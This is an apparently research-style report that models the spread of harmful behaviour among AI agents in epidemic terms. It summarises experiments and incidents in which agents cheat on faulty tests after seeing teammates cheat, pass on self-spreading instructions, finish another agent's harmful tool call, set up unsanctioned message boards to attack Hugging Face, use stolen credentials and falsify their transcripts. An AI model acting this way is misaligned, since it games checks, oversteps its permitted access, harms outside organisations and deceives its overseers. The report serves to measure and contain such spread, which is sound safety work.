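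An operator tracing an error needs a rule for when an agent has adopted it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output asserts the claim or its conclusion would fail without it. Repeating the claim to reject it doesn't count. An agent that writes "the file says the customer approved this, but I can't confirm it" has been exposed to the claim but is not a case.

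Shared causes can make agents behave alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents built on the same model may well agree more often.

### Secondary cases and the size of an outbreak

Imagine a workspace in which 5,000 agents each complete one run. Some of them use a saved password to get past a website that has refused them access. The operator's records show which agents had first read a message or file from an agent that had already done this:

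| | Agents | Agents that acted | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not exposed | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Exposed | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |

At the unexposed agents' rate of 1%, ten of the 1,000 agents in the second row would have broken in without exposure. Subtracting those ten from the row's 60 cases leaves 50 secondary cases. The other 50 cases (40 + 10) are index cases.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of secondary cases that one case causes directly. Here it is 50 / 100, or 0.5. The denominator includes all 100 cases because secondary cases, like index cases, can expose other agents.

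An outbreak consists of an index case and every case that descends from it. On average, an index case causes R cases, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average outbreak is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

For R = 0.5 this gives 2, which matches the 100 cases from 50 index cases. For R = 0.9 it gives 10, so small errors in R change the result more as R approaches 1. Even in this example, random variation alone would give a 95% interval for R of about 0.35 to 0.65, or an average outbreak of 1.5 to 2.9 cases. The real uncertainty is larger, because that interval treats the runs as independent.

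If R is above 1, the sum is infinite. Each generation of cases is on average larger than the one before, until few unaffected agents remain or somebody intervenes. Many outbreaks still end early by chance. If R is 1.5 and cases spread at random through a large population, about 42% of outbreaks die out early, and each of the others reaches about 58% of the agents.

The outcome also depends on how much cases vary in the number of secondary cases they cause. Statisticians describe this with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few cases cause most of the secondary ones. If R is still 1.5 but k is 0.1, about 93% of outbreaks die out. An operator who observed ten outbreaks would then have roughly an even chance of seeing all ten die out, and might wrongly conclude that large ones can't happen.

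Depth is the number of steps from the index case to its most distant descendant. If all 50 secondary cases came from agents that read one file, R would be 0.5 and the depth would be one, and deleting the file early would have prevented all of them. If the 50 cases instead formed a chain, with each agent passing the method to the next, R would still be 0.5 but the depth would be 50, and deleting the first file after the second agent had read it would have prevented none of them.

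The speed of spread is measured by the time between a case and the secondary cases it causes. If that time is 20 minutes and R is 1.5, one index case leads on average to about 58 new cases in the tenth generation, 3 hours and 20 minutes later, so a daily review would come too late to prevent them.

### When the estimate is wrong

The calculation assumes that the outbreaks have finished, that the operator has found all the cases and exposures, and that exposed and unexposed agents would otherwise have behaved alike. The next table shows what the operator would calculate from the same workspace if one of the first two assumptions failed:

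| Problem | Secondary cases | All cases | R | Average outbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| The count ends before 20 secondary cases occur | 30 | 80 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| The records miss half of the exposures | 22 | 100 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| The monitor finds 90% of cases among exposed agents but 60% among the others | 48 | 78 | 0.62 | 2.6 |

Missing exposures move 500 exposed agents, with their 30 cases, into the unexposed group. This lowers the case count in the exposed group and raises the rate that the operator expects without exposure from 1% to about 1.6%. The last problem is likely to arise during an investigation, because staff who find one case search hardest among the agents connected to it. If the monitor missed the same share of cases in both groups, R would stay at 0.5, although the total would be too low. But when the monitor misses a case, the operator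 can also miss the exposures that case caused.

Agents that share files often share a task as well, so the exposed and unexposed groups may not be comparable. Suppose the website's refusal made the task impossible for 800 of the exposed agents but only 400 of the unexposed ones, and 20 of those 400 (5%) broke in. Even without exposure, the operator should expect about 40 cases among the 800 and one among the other 200 exposed agents. Only 19 of the 60 cases would then be secondary, and R would be 0.19. If exposed agents with the impossible task would have broken in at a rate slightly above 5% without exposure, there might have been no spread.

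### Finding out whether exposure was the cause

The best evidence comes from randomly choosing which agents are exposed. In a practice workspace with simulated tools, researchers could give 500 agents a file that describes how to use the password and another 500 a harmless file of similar length. If 30 agents in the first group break in and five in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the file raised the break-in rate by about five percentage points.

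The two groups must not be able to communicate. Otherwise an agent that read the harmful file could expose agents in the other group, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Researchers can avoid this by running many separate workspaces and choosing at random which ones receive the harmful file. They then have to compare whole workspaces, because agents that share a workspace influence each other.

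An operator can test how a harmful message affected an agent by replaying a recorded run with simulated tools, continuing it 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. If the agent breaks into a system in 60 of the continuations with the message and 55 of those without it, the message probably had little effect in that run. The operator shouldn't run this test live by knowingly letting a harmful message through.

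The order of events can rule out some explanations. An agent that broke in at 10:05 can't have learned the method from a file it opened at 10:20. If 6% of the agents that opened the shared folder before the harmful file existed also broke in, something else about that folder's users, such as their task, probably explains the high rate.

The timing of cases is less conclusive. A shared cause, such as a website starting to refuse access, often produces many cases at once, while transmission produces successive waves. But a shared cause can also produce waves if an operator starts its agents in hourly batches, and fast transmission can look like a single burst.

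### An epidemic account of collective loss of control

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, use epidemic theory to explain how a group of agents could get out of control when each agent rarely misbehaves by itself. They divide the process into three parts:

- Onset: an agent starts a harmful course of action on an ordinary task without having seen another agent do so. This may be very rare per decision, but a large group of agents makes many decisions.
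- Spread: the agent passes on its plan, and another agent both receives it and acts on it.
- Recovery: the agent notices the problem and stops, or the operator isolates or resets it.

The harmful plan is in the agent's working context, and the model's weights do not change. An agent that recovers therefore has no lasting immunity and can take up the same plan again after a reset.

When all agents are alike, Wu and colleagues calculate R as the number of agents that one case exposes before it ends, times the chance that an exposed agent adopts the plan. In the invented workspace, 100 cases exposed 1,000 agents, or ten each, and exposure raised the chance of a break-in by five percentage points, so R is again 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. If a case typically lasts five hours and exposes two agents an hour, stopping it after two and a half hours would halve R.

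The best remedy depends on how high R is. With 50 index cases and an R of 0.5, the workspace has 100 cases in total. Halving the number of index cases cuts the total to 50, whereas halving R cuts it to about 67. With an R of 0.9, the total is 500. Halving the number of index cases then cuts it to 250, whereas halving R cuts it to about 91.

Spread needs to be measured both within and between models, because an agent may be more easily influenced by another model than by a copy of itself. Suppose each case in a model A agent causes, on average, 0.2 cases among other A agents and 2 among B agents. Each case in a model B agent causes 0.5 among A agents and 0.2 among other B agents. Testing each model only with its own copies would give an R of 0.2 for both. In a workspace that contains both models, the overall R is 0.2 + √(2 × 0.5), or 1.2, so outbreaks could grow.

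#### The RogueHandoff test

To measure how readily agents adopt a harmful plan, the researchers built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 workplace scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software release. Each model went through every scenario under three conditions: a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, and a half-finished piece of work in which another agent was about to do the same harmful thing. In the third condition, the only new instruction was "Continue".

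A modified version of the model Qwen-27B, with weakened refusals, had produced the half-finished work. Its last step was a harmful tool call that had not yet run. A protected log counted only harmful actions that the second agent then carried out itself. For the four models that could receive the unfinished call in its original form, the results were:

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unfinished work |
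|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

These agents almost never started the harmful action during normal work, but they often finished it when another agent had started it. Three of the models were much more likely to act on the unfinished work than on a direct request. For Qwen, the difference was one scenario out of 20, which could easily be chance. A model's refusal of harmful requests therefore does not reliably predict whether it will finish harmful work that another agent started.

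The tool call itself seems to matter. In a follow-up, the researchers cut the unfinished work short at different points. glm-5.3-flash caused harm in six of the 22 cases that included a complete tool call and in none of the other 38. deepseek-v4-flash caused no harm in any of its 60 shortened cases, but it didn't complete any of them safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved, so a count of harmful actions alone would make it look more resistant than it was.

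These percentages are not suitable as the adoption rate in the formula for R, because the test places the harmful history directly in the agent's context and tells the agent to continue. An agent that finds a stranger's note in a shared folder may ignore it. Using the percentages could therefore overstate spread, since with ten exposures per case, even 40% would give an R of 4. The test also ends after one step, so it can't show whether the second agent would pass the plan on. It doesn't show that onset is rare either, because with one attempt at each of 20 scenarios, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

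Wu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and did not observe an outbreak. Their network test and RogueHandoff show, in separate experiments, that two things an outbreak needs can occur: a route and a willing recipient. Their account plausibly explains how rare failures could become a collective one, but it still needs a test that tracks a single plan as it passes through several agents.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

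Agents come into contact with each other differently from people. Thousands can read the same file within a minute, while two agents used in the same office may have no way to reach each other. An operator can also stop all its agents at once, delete their memories or replace the model, so the reproduction number R may change completely within an hour.

This objection is stronger against forecasts than against counts. The calculation of 50 secondary cases out of 100 describes what happened, whatever the pattern of contact, but predicting how many agents the next outbreak will reach requires assumptions about that pattern. *AgentWorm* (2026), which simulates the spread of malicious instructions, assumes that each agent has the same average number of contacts per cycle and that 5% of cases end in each cycle. R values can also easily mislead. The paper's curves are labelled from 2 to 4.2, but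 those are new cases per cycle, and the range over the whole life of a case is 21 to 32.

Resets may also be less effective than they appear. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. For example, by the time an operator resets an agent and deletes a file containing a password, another agent may already have copied the password into its memory or a reusable script. Unless the operator also finds those copies, the behaviour may return weeks later and look like a new index case.

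A network model replaces average contact with the actual links between agents. Xie and colleagues build theirs from message logs. An agent adopts an error from each connected agent with probability β per round and drops it with probability δ. A small error tends to grow at first if:

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius, which measures how strongly the network can amplify an error. In a network of 100 agents where one coordinator exchanges messages with the other 99, and those 99 have no other contacts, the average agent has about two links, but ρ is √99, or about 10. If β is 5% and δ is 20%, multiplying β by the average number of links gives about 0.1, which is below δ and suggests that errors die out. Multiplying β by ρ gives about 0.5, which is above δ and correctly shows that errors can grow. The operator could then concentrate its checks on the coordinator.

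Xie and colleagues tested their model on four arrangements of agents, and it closely reproduced the average course of the error in all of them. But the fitted value of β ranged from 0.37 in a decentralised group to 0.92 in a layered one, so an operator shouldn't use a value measured in one arrangement for another. The growth condition can also miss spread in a chain where agents only pass work forward, because ρ is zero there even though an error in the first step can still reach the last.

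A single R is enough to track a large group of similar agents that use the same files. A network model is better when a few agents or files have many connections, when permissions differ, or when the operator wants to know which link to cut. For a team of six agents, neither is necessary, because staff can trace each step in the records.

### Reach into outside systems

An event can affect many outside systems without spreading to another agent. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package during a hacking exercise. The package was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

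One of them was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The malicious code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure, including a database. Claude had not chosen this company as a target. Anthropic later found no coordination with other agents, so the incident had no secondary cases, and an operator that measured only R would have missed its most serious effects.

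The number of systems affected depends on what counts as an effect. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. That is about 600 times as many targets as the 15 systems that ran the package in the earlier incident, but in each case the model went on to enter one company's infrastructure. An operator should therefore record separately how many outside systems its agents contacted, how many ran the agents' code or gave them access, and how many lost data or credentials.

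It also needs to count organisations and people. Fifteen systems could belong to 15 companies or to one, and a single database can hold the details of thousands of customers. Averages hide the worst cases. If 90 of the 100 break-ins in the invented workspace affected one outside system each and one of the others, like the package, affected 15, the average would still be about one system per case.

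An operator that waited for complaints would seriously undercount the spread. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July disclosure had noticed the intrusion. The operator has to search its own records of outgoing traffic and then ask the affected organisations what happened on their side. It should keep counting after the agent has stopped, because stolen credentials work until someone changes them, and copies of a package can remain in use after the registry has removed it.

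## What experiments and the Hugging Face incident show about spread

Wu and colleagues' tests stopped after one agent had finished another's harmful work. Two other sets of experiments followed behaviour through several agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case with records that outside investigators could examine.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether coding agents cheat more after seeing a teammate cheat. The preprint, published in November 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent is one model session, so a team member that works for three rounds counts three times. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the design, sample size and main outcome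 before collecting data.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents could submit correct code and fail, or point out the mistake in the test. An agent cheated if it got a program past the faulty test, for instance by making it return the wrong answer. A separate program flagged suspected cheats. Language models that weren't told which condition a submission came from then read all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the others.

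Agents in teams could also open a shared file containing their teammates' code from the previous round. In most conditions, the file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Correct code failed these tests, so it was labelled "rejected", while successful cheats were labelled "accepted".

In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, with 78 agents in each condition:

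| Model | No cheat shown | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single cheat had most of the effect. Of the 78 gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw one cheat, about 75 cheated. Going by the first column, about 34 would have cheated anyway, which leaves 41 secondary cases. For gpt-4.1, about 67 cheated and only 7 would have done so anyway, which leaves 60.

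The rate for gpt-5.6-luna without exposure was high largely because a sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. An operator could therefore produce index cases just by telling agents how it checks their work.

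Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate in this setting could be as high as about 3.5%. The result may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### The effect of a rejection

If agents copy a cheat because the system seems to permit it, rejecting the cheat should stop them. It helped, but many agents still cheated. These results all come from gpt-5.6-luna:

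| What the shared file contained | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 6% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The first and third rows also leave out the sentence about how acceptance works. The last two rows give the most reliable comparison, because they come from the same experiment and differ only in the note about the audit.

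The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. An operator that measured only the reviewer's accuracy would have missed these 59 cases.

Vaid gives two explanations, and the results support both. An accepted label may work as permission, which would explain why reversing it reduced cheating. The file also shows agents a working method, which may be why many copied a cheat even after a rejection. Removing rejected cheats from the file might therefore help more than labelling them, but Vaid didn't test that.

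Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning written in the shared file instead of the chat had almost no effect.

### What the experimental control establishes

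Here the experimenter decided what each agent saw, and each comparison used the same model and the same set of problems. As with random assignment, a large difference between conditions is therefore very unlikely to come from anything except the contents of the file and instructions. In ordinary logs, agents that see a cheat may also have harder tasks, which could explain a difference in their behaviour.

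Some of the study's figures are weaker evidence. In the teams whose file filled up with their own work, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But no one assigned what each agent saw, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted its teammates too.

The same caution applies to the largest experiment, which used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 live agents. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

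Some of this cheating had a shared cause. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round had apparently not seen any cheating, but they had seen honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%.

If most of that 11% were unexposed, at least 8% of unexposed agents cheated in that round, well above the 2% reported. The 2% may be an average that includes networks with warnings and a second problem on which none of 3,055 agents cheated. If so, the gap on the first problem was smaller than the gap between 44% and 2%.

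The number of cheats grew by about 40% a round, but this growth rate isn't R, because agents that cheated in one round could cheat again in the next. The 30% also comes from a single problem and only 764 live agents in four networks. With so few networks, Vaid could not establish whether a network's shape affected how far cheating spread. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. A difference in that direction is plausible, because exposures in a clustered network overlap and reach fewer new agents.

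The study does not establish how often a first cheat arises in deployed systems, because Vaid planted it in most experiments. It also covers only programming problems with one faulty test. An agent that copies another's code for satisfying such a test may still refuse to break into a company, which is a very different act.

### Passing on an instruction

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and instructions that lead agents to pass them on once adopted. They used another language model to write candidate messages, kept the ones that spread best, and had the model revise those over several generations. Because the messages were selected for spreading, the resulting infection rates would overstate how much an ordinary message spreads.

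In their first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, a language model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adopting an idea rarely led agents, even those based on Gemini, to take seriously harmful actions.

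The measure could also miss cases, because an agent that took up an idea about AI welfare without writing it to its memory files would have counted as uninfected. DeepSeek agents didn't write the idea to theirs, and the researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability.

The second set-up was a chain. Two agents met for ten turns each, after which the software erased their conversation but kept their files. An infected agent then met new agents, for up to ten steps. For instructions to carry out an action, such as posting an advertisement or deleting files, success depended heavily on where the infected agent had stored the instruction:

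| Source of the instruction | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | New agent didn't take it up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, stored in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, stored in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later attempts came from agents that had the message in their standing instructions, so the average infection rate after the first step was about 50%. At that rate, an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two new agents on average before being reset. The experiment can't give R, because the researchers chose the number of meetings.

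#### Weakening over several steps

The infection rate of the action instructions fell slightly at the second step and then stayed about the same. Broader ideas often kept spreading, but their content changed because agents retold them in their own words and mixed them with their existing instructions. For example, an instruction to promote AI rights became a general appeal to take other minds seriously. An operator that searched only for the original wording would lose track of such an outbreak while it was still spreading. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

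Network shape also affected spread. In the coding team, far fewer agents took up an idea when the infected agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to pass it to the others. The researchers had developed the infected agent's messages in teams where it could contact everyone, so the difference may partly reflect messages that were poorly suited to being passed on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that continued contact helps an idea survive in a team because agents keep reinforcing it. Ideas that had worked in the coding team did less well in the chain, which fits this explanation. However, the chain also erased conversations and gave agents different standing instructions. To isolate the effect of contact, researchers would need to vary only the number of turns.

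A short warning about self-spreading instructions made agents almost completely resistant to them. The researchers then tried more than 150 messages against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and none spread beyond one step. Agents with a coding task also spread the instructions less, mostly because infected agents focused on the task and failed to pass the instructions on.

There is little sign of such spread outside the laboratory. In a collection of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers found about 2,000 that were meant to start it. In each campaign, a few accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity soon died down when they stopped. The search relied on keywords and similar wording, so it could have missed an idea that agents had thoroughly rephrased.

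### Why the two kinds of spread differ

A shortcut like the one in Vaid's experiments helps the agent that copies it. That agent doesn't have to persuade others, because later readers of the shared file see its code. An instruction like those in *Mind Viruses* usually distracts from the assigned task, and it spreads only if one agent sends it and another accepts it. Vaid's 96% therefore measures only the chance that an exposed agent copies a cheat, whereas the 50% in the chain also includes the chance that an infected agent tries to expose another.

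Self-spreading instructions and shortcuts also call for different remedies. Giving agents a real task slowed the spread of instructions, but the shortcut was attractive because agents couldn't complete their task honestly. A general warning protected agents against self-spreading instructions, though it might do nothing against a useful shortcut, which needn't contain any request to pass it on. For shortcuts, an operator would do better to correct the faulty test or keep unverified work out of the shared file.

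### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began in ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to break into a practice target through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research staff member, reconstructs what the agents did:

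| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From May | Agents in training at OpenAI used unsanctioned message boards, by OpenAI's account |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to an internal software store, where they were also leaving each other messages |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a new store, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the tests and launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other |
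| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, including the main one |
| 10 July | An agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds joined the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents |

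About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents wanted information about the program that scored their work. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject any solution that hadn't used the specified weakness. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had. Hundreds of agents shared this false belief, and it helped motivate the attack.

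OpenAI said in a conference presentation that the behaviour began in earlier training, but METR did not investigate this. The dates suggest that agents were not relying only on old messages, because OpenAI had erased the earlier board on 6 July and agents still set up another within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR examined. The tendency to set up boards may have come from training, from the impossible tasks or from both. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some training tasks, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

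### What the published figures can measure

The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 participants. This attack rate covers everyone who used the board over several days, including agents that had stopped before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board and had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The second figure better measures how agents responded once the attack was under way.

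OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that found the board were at most about 6% of the total. Joining the attack was common among agents already using the board, but neither percentage applies to the whole test.

The figures aren't enough to calculate a useful R, the average number of secondary cases per case. Suppose one agent started the attack and the other 699 joined because of it, directly or through others. R over the whole attack would be 699/700, or almost 1. If 100 agents had started independently, it would be 600/700, or 0.86. This average is below 1 in any finished outbreak, because at least one case wasn't caused by an earlier one. To measure how fast the attack grew, an investigator would need R for the first few generations, which requires knowing which agent's message led which other agent to join.

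In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent (30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%). This percentage measures exposure to the coordinator's requests, but doesn't show how many of the nine runs would have acted differently without them.

A harmless example shows how an investigator can tell copying from independent invention. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea. Later still, an agent opened an existing mailbox, noted the new convention and made its own. Only this last case has a record of an agent seeing the idea and then copying it, and a count of mailboxes would not distinguish it from the other two.

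Estimating how much the board contributed would also require a comparison group. METR searched for transcripts of agents that had used the board, so it had no sample of agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board. The timing still makes transmission very likely, because participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours of a working method appearing there. But this rise doesn't show how many agents would have looked for a way into Hugging Face on their own.

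The account of how far the agents reached into outside systems is incomplete as well. Agents also took over a cloud workspace belonging to another company's customer and used it in the attack. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the damage or any other targets.

#### The investigators' limits

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. It estimates that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some communication took place elsewhere, and many transcripts had small gaps.

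The investigators had far too little time to read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and caught several mistakes in its work. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. The figures for agents' motives depend especially heavily on this analysis. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as following an assignment or division of labour. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

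### What the falsified transcripts do to the counts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, so they didn't accurately show what the agent had done. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. But its search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board rather than from the transcripts. METR also looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The copy may not match what agents originally posted, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them delete or edit messages. METR considers it unlikely that they made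 significant changes.

The number of attackers is also unlikely to be far off. Even if METR had put all 96 agents in the wrong group, the total would be between 604 and 796, or 50% to 66% of the participants. That range accounts only for the falsification METR detected.

Tracing who influenced whom is more vulnerable to falsified transcripts, since one false record can break a chain. If 7.4% of transcripts contain falsifications, distributed at random, a chain of four agents has about a 26% chance of including at least one such transcript. Many of these falsifications would not affect the relevant step, but an investigator should still confirm each link from the board or another record outside the agent's control before calculating R or depth.

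### Where the incident and the experiments agree

In both Vaid's experiments and the incident, agents had tasks they couldn't complete within the rules, and other agents supplied a workaround. Knowing the rules often didn't stop them. Vaid's instructions forbade the cheat, and many of the agents at OpenAI recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is close to Vaid's permission explanation, although an agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its behaviour.

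Objections from other agents could stop an agent in both settings, at least from taking a specific action. During the incident, one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. But no agent in METR's data tried to alert a human, and the attack as a whole continued.

Conditions in the incident also resembled those under which instructions lasted longest in *Mind Viruses*. Agents stayed in contact for days, and the board held thousands of files that they could reuse exactly, so methods could spread without repeated retelling. But harmful ideas in *Mind Viruses* spread less readily than harmless ones, while nearly every agent active on the board joined the attack. The most likely reason for this difference is that the attack seemed useful for the agents' own tasks. The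 model may also have mattered, since METR describes the internal research model as highly persistent and neither set of experiments tested it.

The experiments and the incident also suggest that erasing what agents have shared removes only part of the problem. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. This removed most of the effect of exposure, but not the 32% rate that occurred without it. At OpenAI, the impossible tasks and the models' tendencies also remained after the old messages had gone, and agents soon built another board.

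## Tracking change, setting limits and reporting the figures

An operator that estimates its event rate every month needs a small set of figures that managers can compare over time. For the month in which its monitor flagged 2,000 runs, the imagined operator might report that 270 of the 300 confirmed events were minor and 30 were moderate, and that both events in the audit sample of 10,000 unflagged runs were minor.

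| Severity | Confirmed | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 270 | 470 | 294 to 991 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 30 to 398 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0 to 368 |

Below the table, the operator should give the month, the denominator (1,000,000 runs), the coverage (100%), the monitor's version and the size of the audit sample. With a million runs, each figure in the table is also a rate per million.

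The upper limit of 368 severe events is high only because the audit was small. If the agents and the monitor stay the same, a year of such audits without a severe event would lower the limit to about 31 a month. A manager who saw only the zero would not know how little evidence supported it.

### When the monitor changes

The next month, the operator installs a better monitor, and sensitivity rises from 60% to 72%. The agents behave as before, so there are again 500 events, but staff now confirm 360 instead of 300. A manager who looked only at confirmed events would conclude that harmful behaviour had risen by 20%. Dividing each count by the monitor's sensitivity shows that nothing has changed:

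300 / 0.60 = 360 / 0.72 = 500

In practice the operator doesn't know either sensitivity exactly, and its monthly audit is too small to reveal the improvement, because the sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 1.4 missed events instead of 2. Running both monitors on the same month's runs works much better. If staff confirm 300 events among the old monitor's flags and 360 among the new one's, the difference must come from the monitors. The operator could also run the new monitor on the previous month's stored transcripts.

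A fall in sensitivity is more dangerous because it looks like a fall in harmful behaviour. At a sensitivity of 48%, confirmed events would drop to 240 even if the true number stayed at 500.

OpenAI changed its detection and its model at about the same time in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It then added monitoring of whole runs and changed the model's training. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, and that the new controls caught far more of the misaligned actions. The difference between ordinary alert counts before and after the pause would therefore reflect changes in both detection and behaviour.

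### Control charts for common events

Even if nothing changes, the count of confirmed events will vary from month to month. A control chart helps an operator tell this ordinary variation from a real change. It plots each month's count against the long-run average, with an upper and a lower limit. If events are independent, the standard deviation of a count is about its square root, and the usual limits are three standard deviations from the average:

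300 ± 3 × √300 = 300 ± 52

A count between 248 and 352 gives little reason to look for a special cause. The better monitor's 360 events would exceed the upper limit, so the operator has to start a new chart when it changes the monitor. The new chart would have an average of 360 and limits of 303 and 417. If the number of runs varies, the operator can plot the rate r instead, with limits of r ± 3√(r/N) for N runs.

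Limits this wide keep false alarms rare. An operator with 40 monthly charts plots 480 points a year, and about one would fall outside the limits by chance. Limits of two standard deviations would produce about 22 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop investigating them. But wide limits are slow to reveal small changes. If harmful behaviour rose by 10%, each month's count would have about a one-in-nine chance of crossing the upper limit.

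Limits that assume independent events are too narrow when the events are connected. If agents copy each other so often that the monthly count has four times the variance it would have with independent events, the limits should be twice as far apart. The operator can estimate the variance from past months and keep a separate chart of clusters to see whether harmful behaviour is starting more often or spreading further.

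### Acting on a single event

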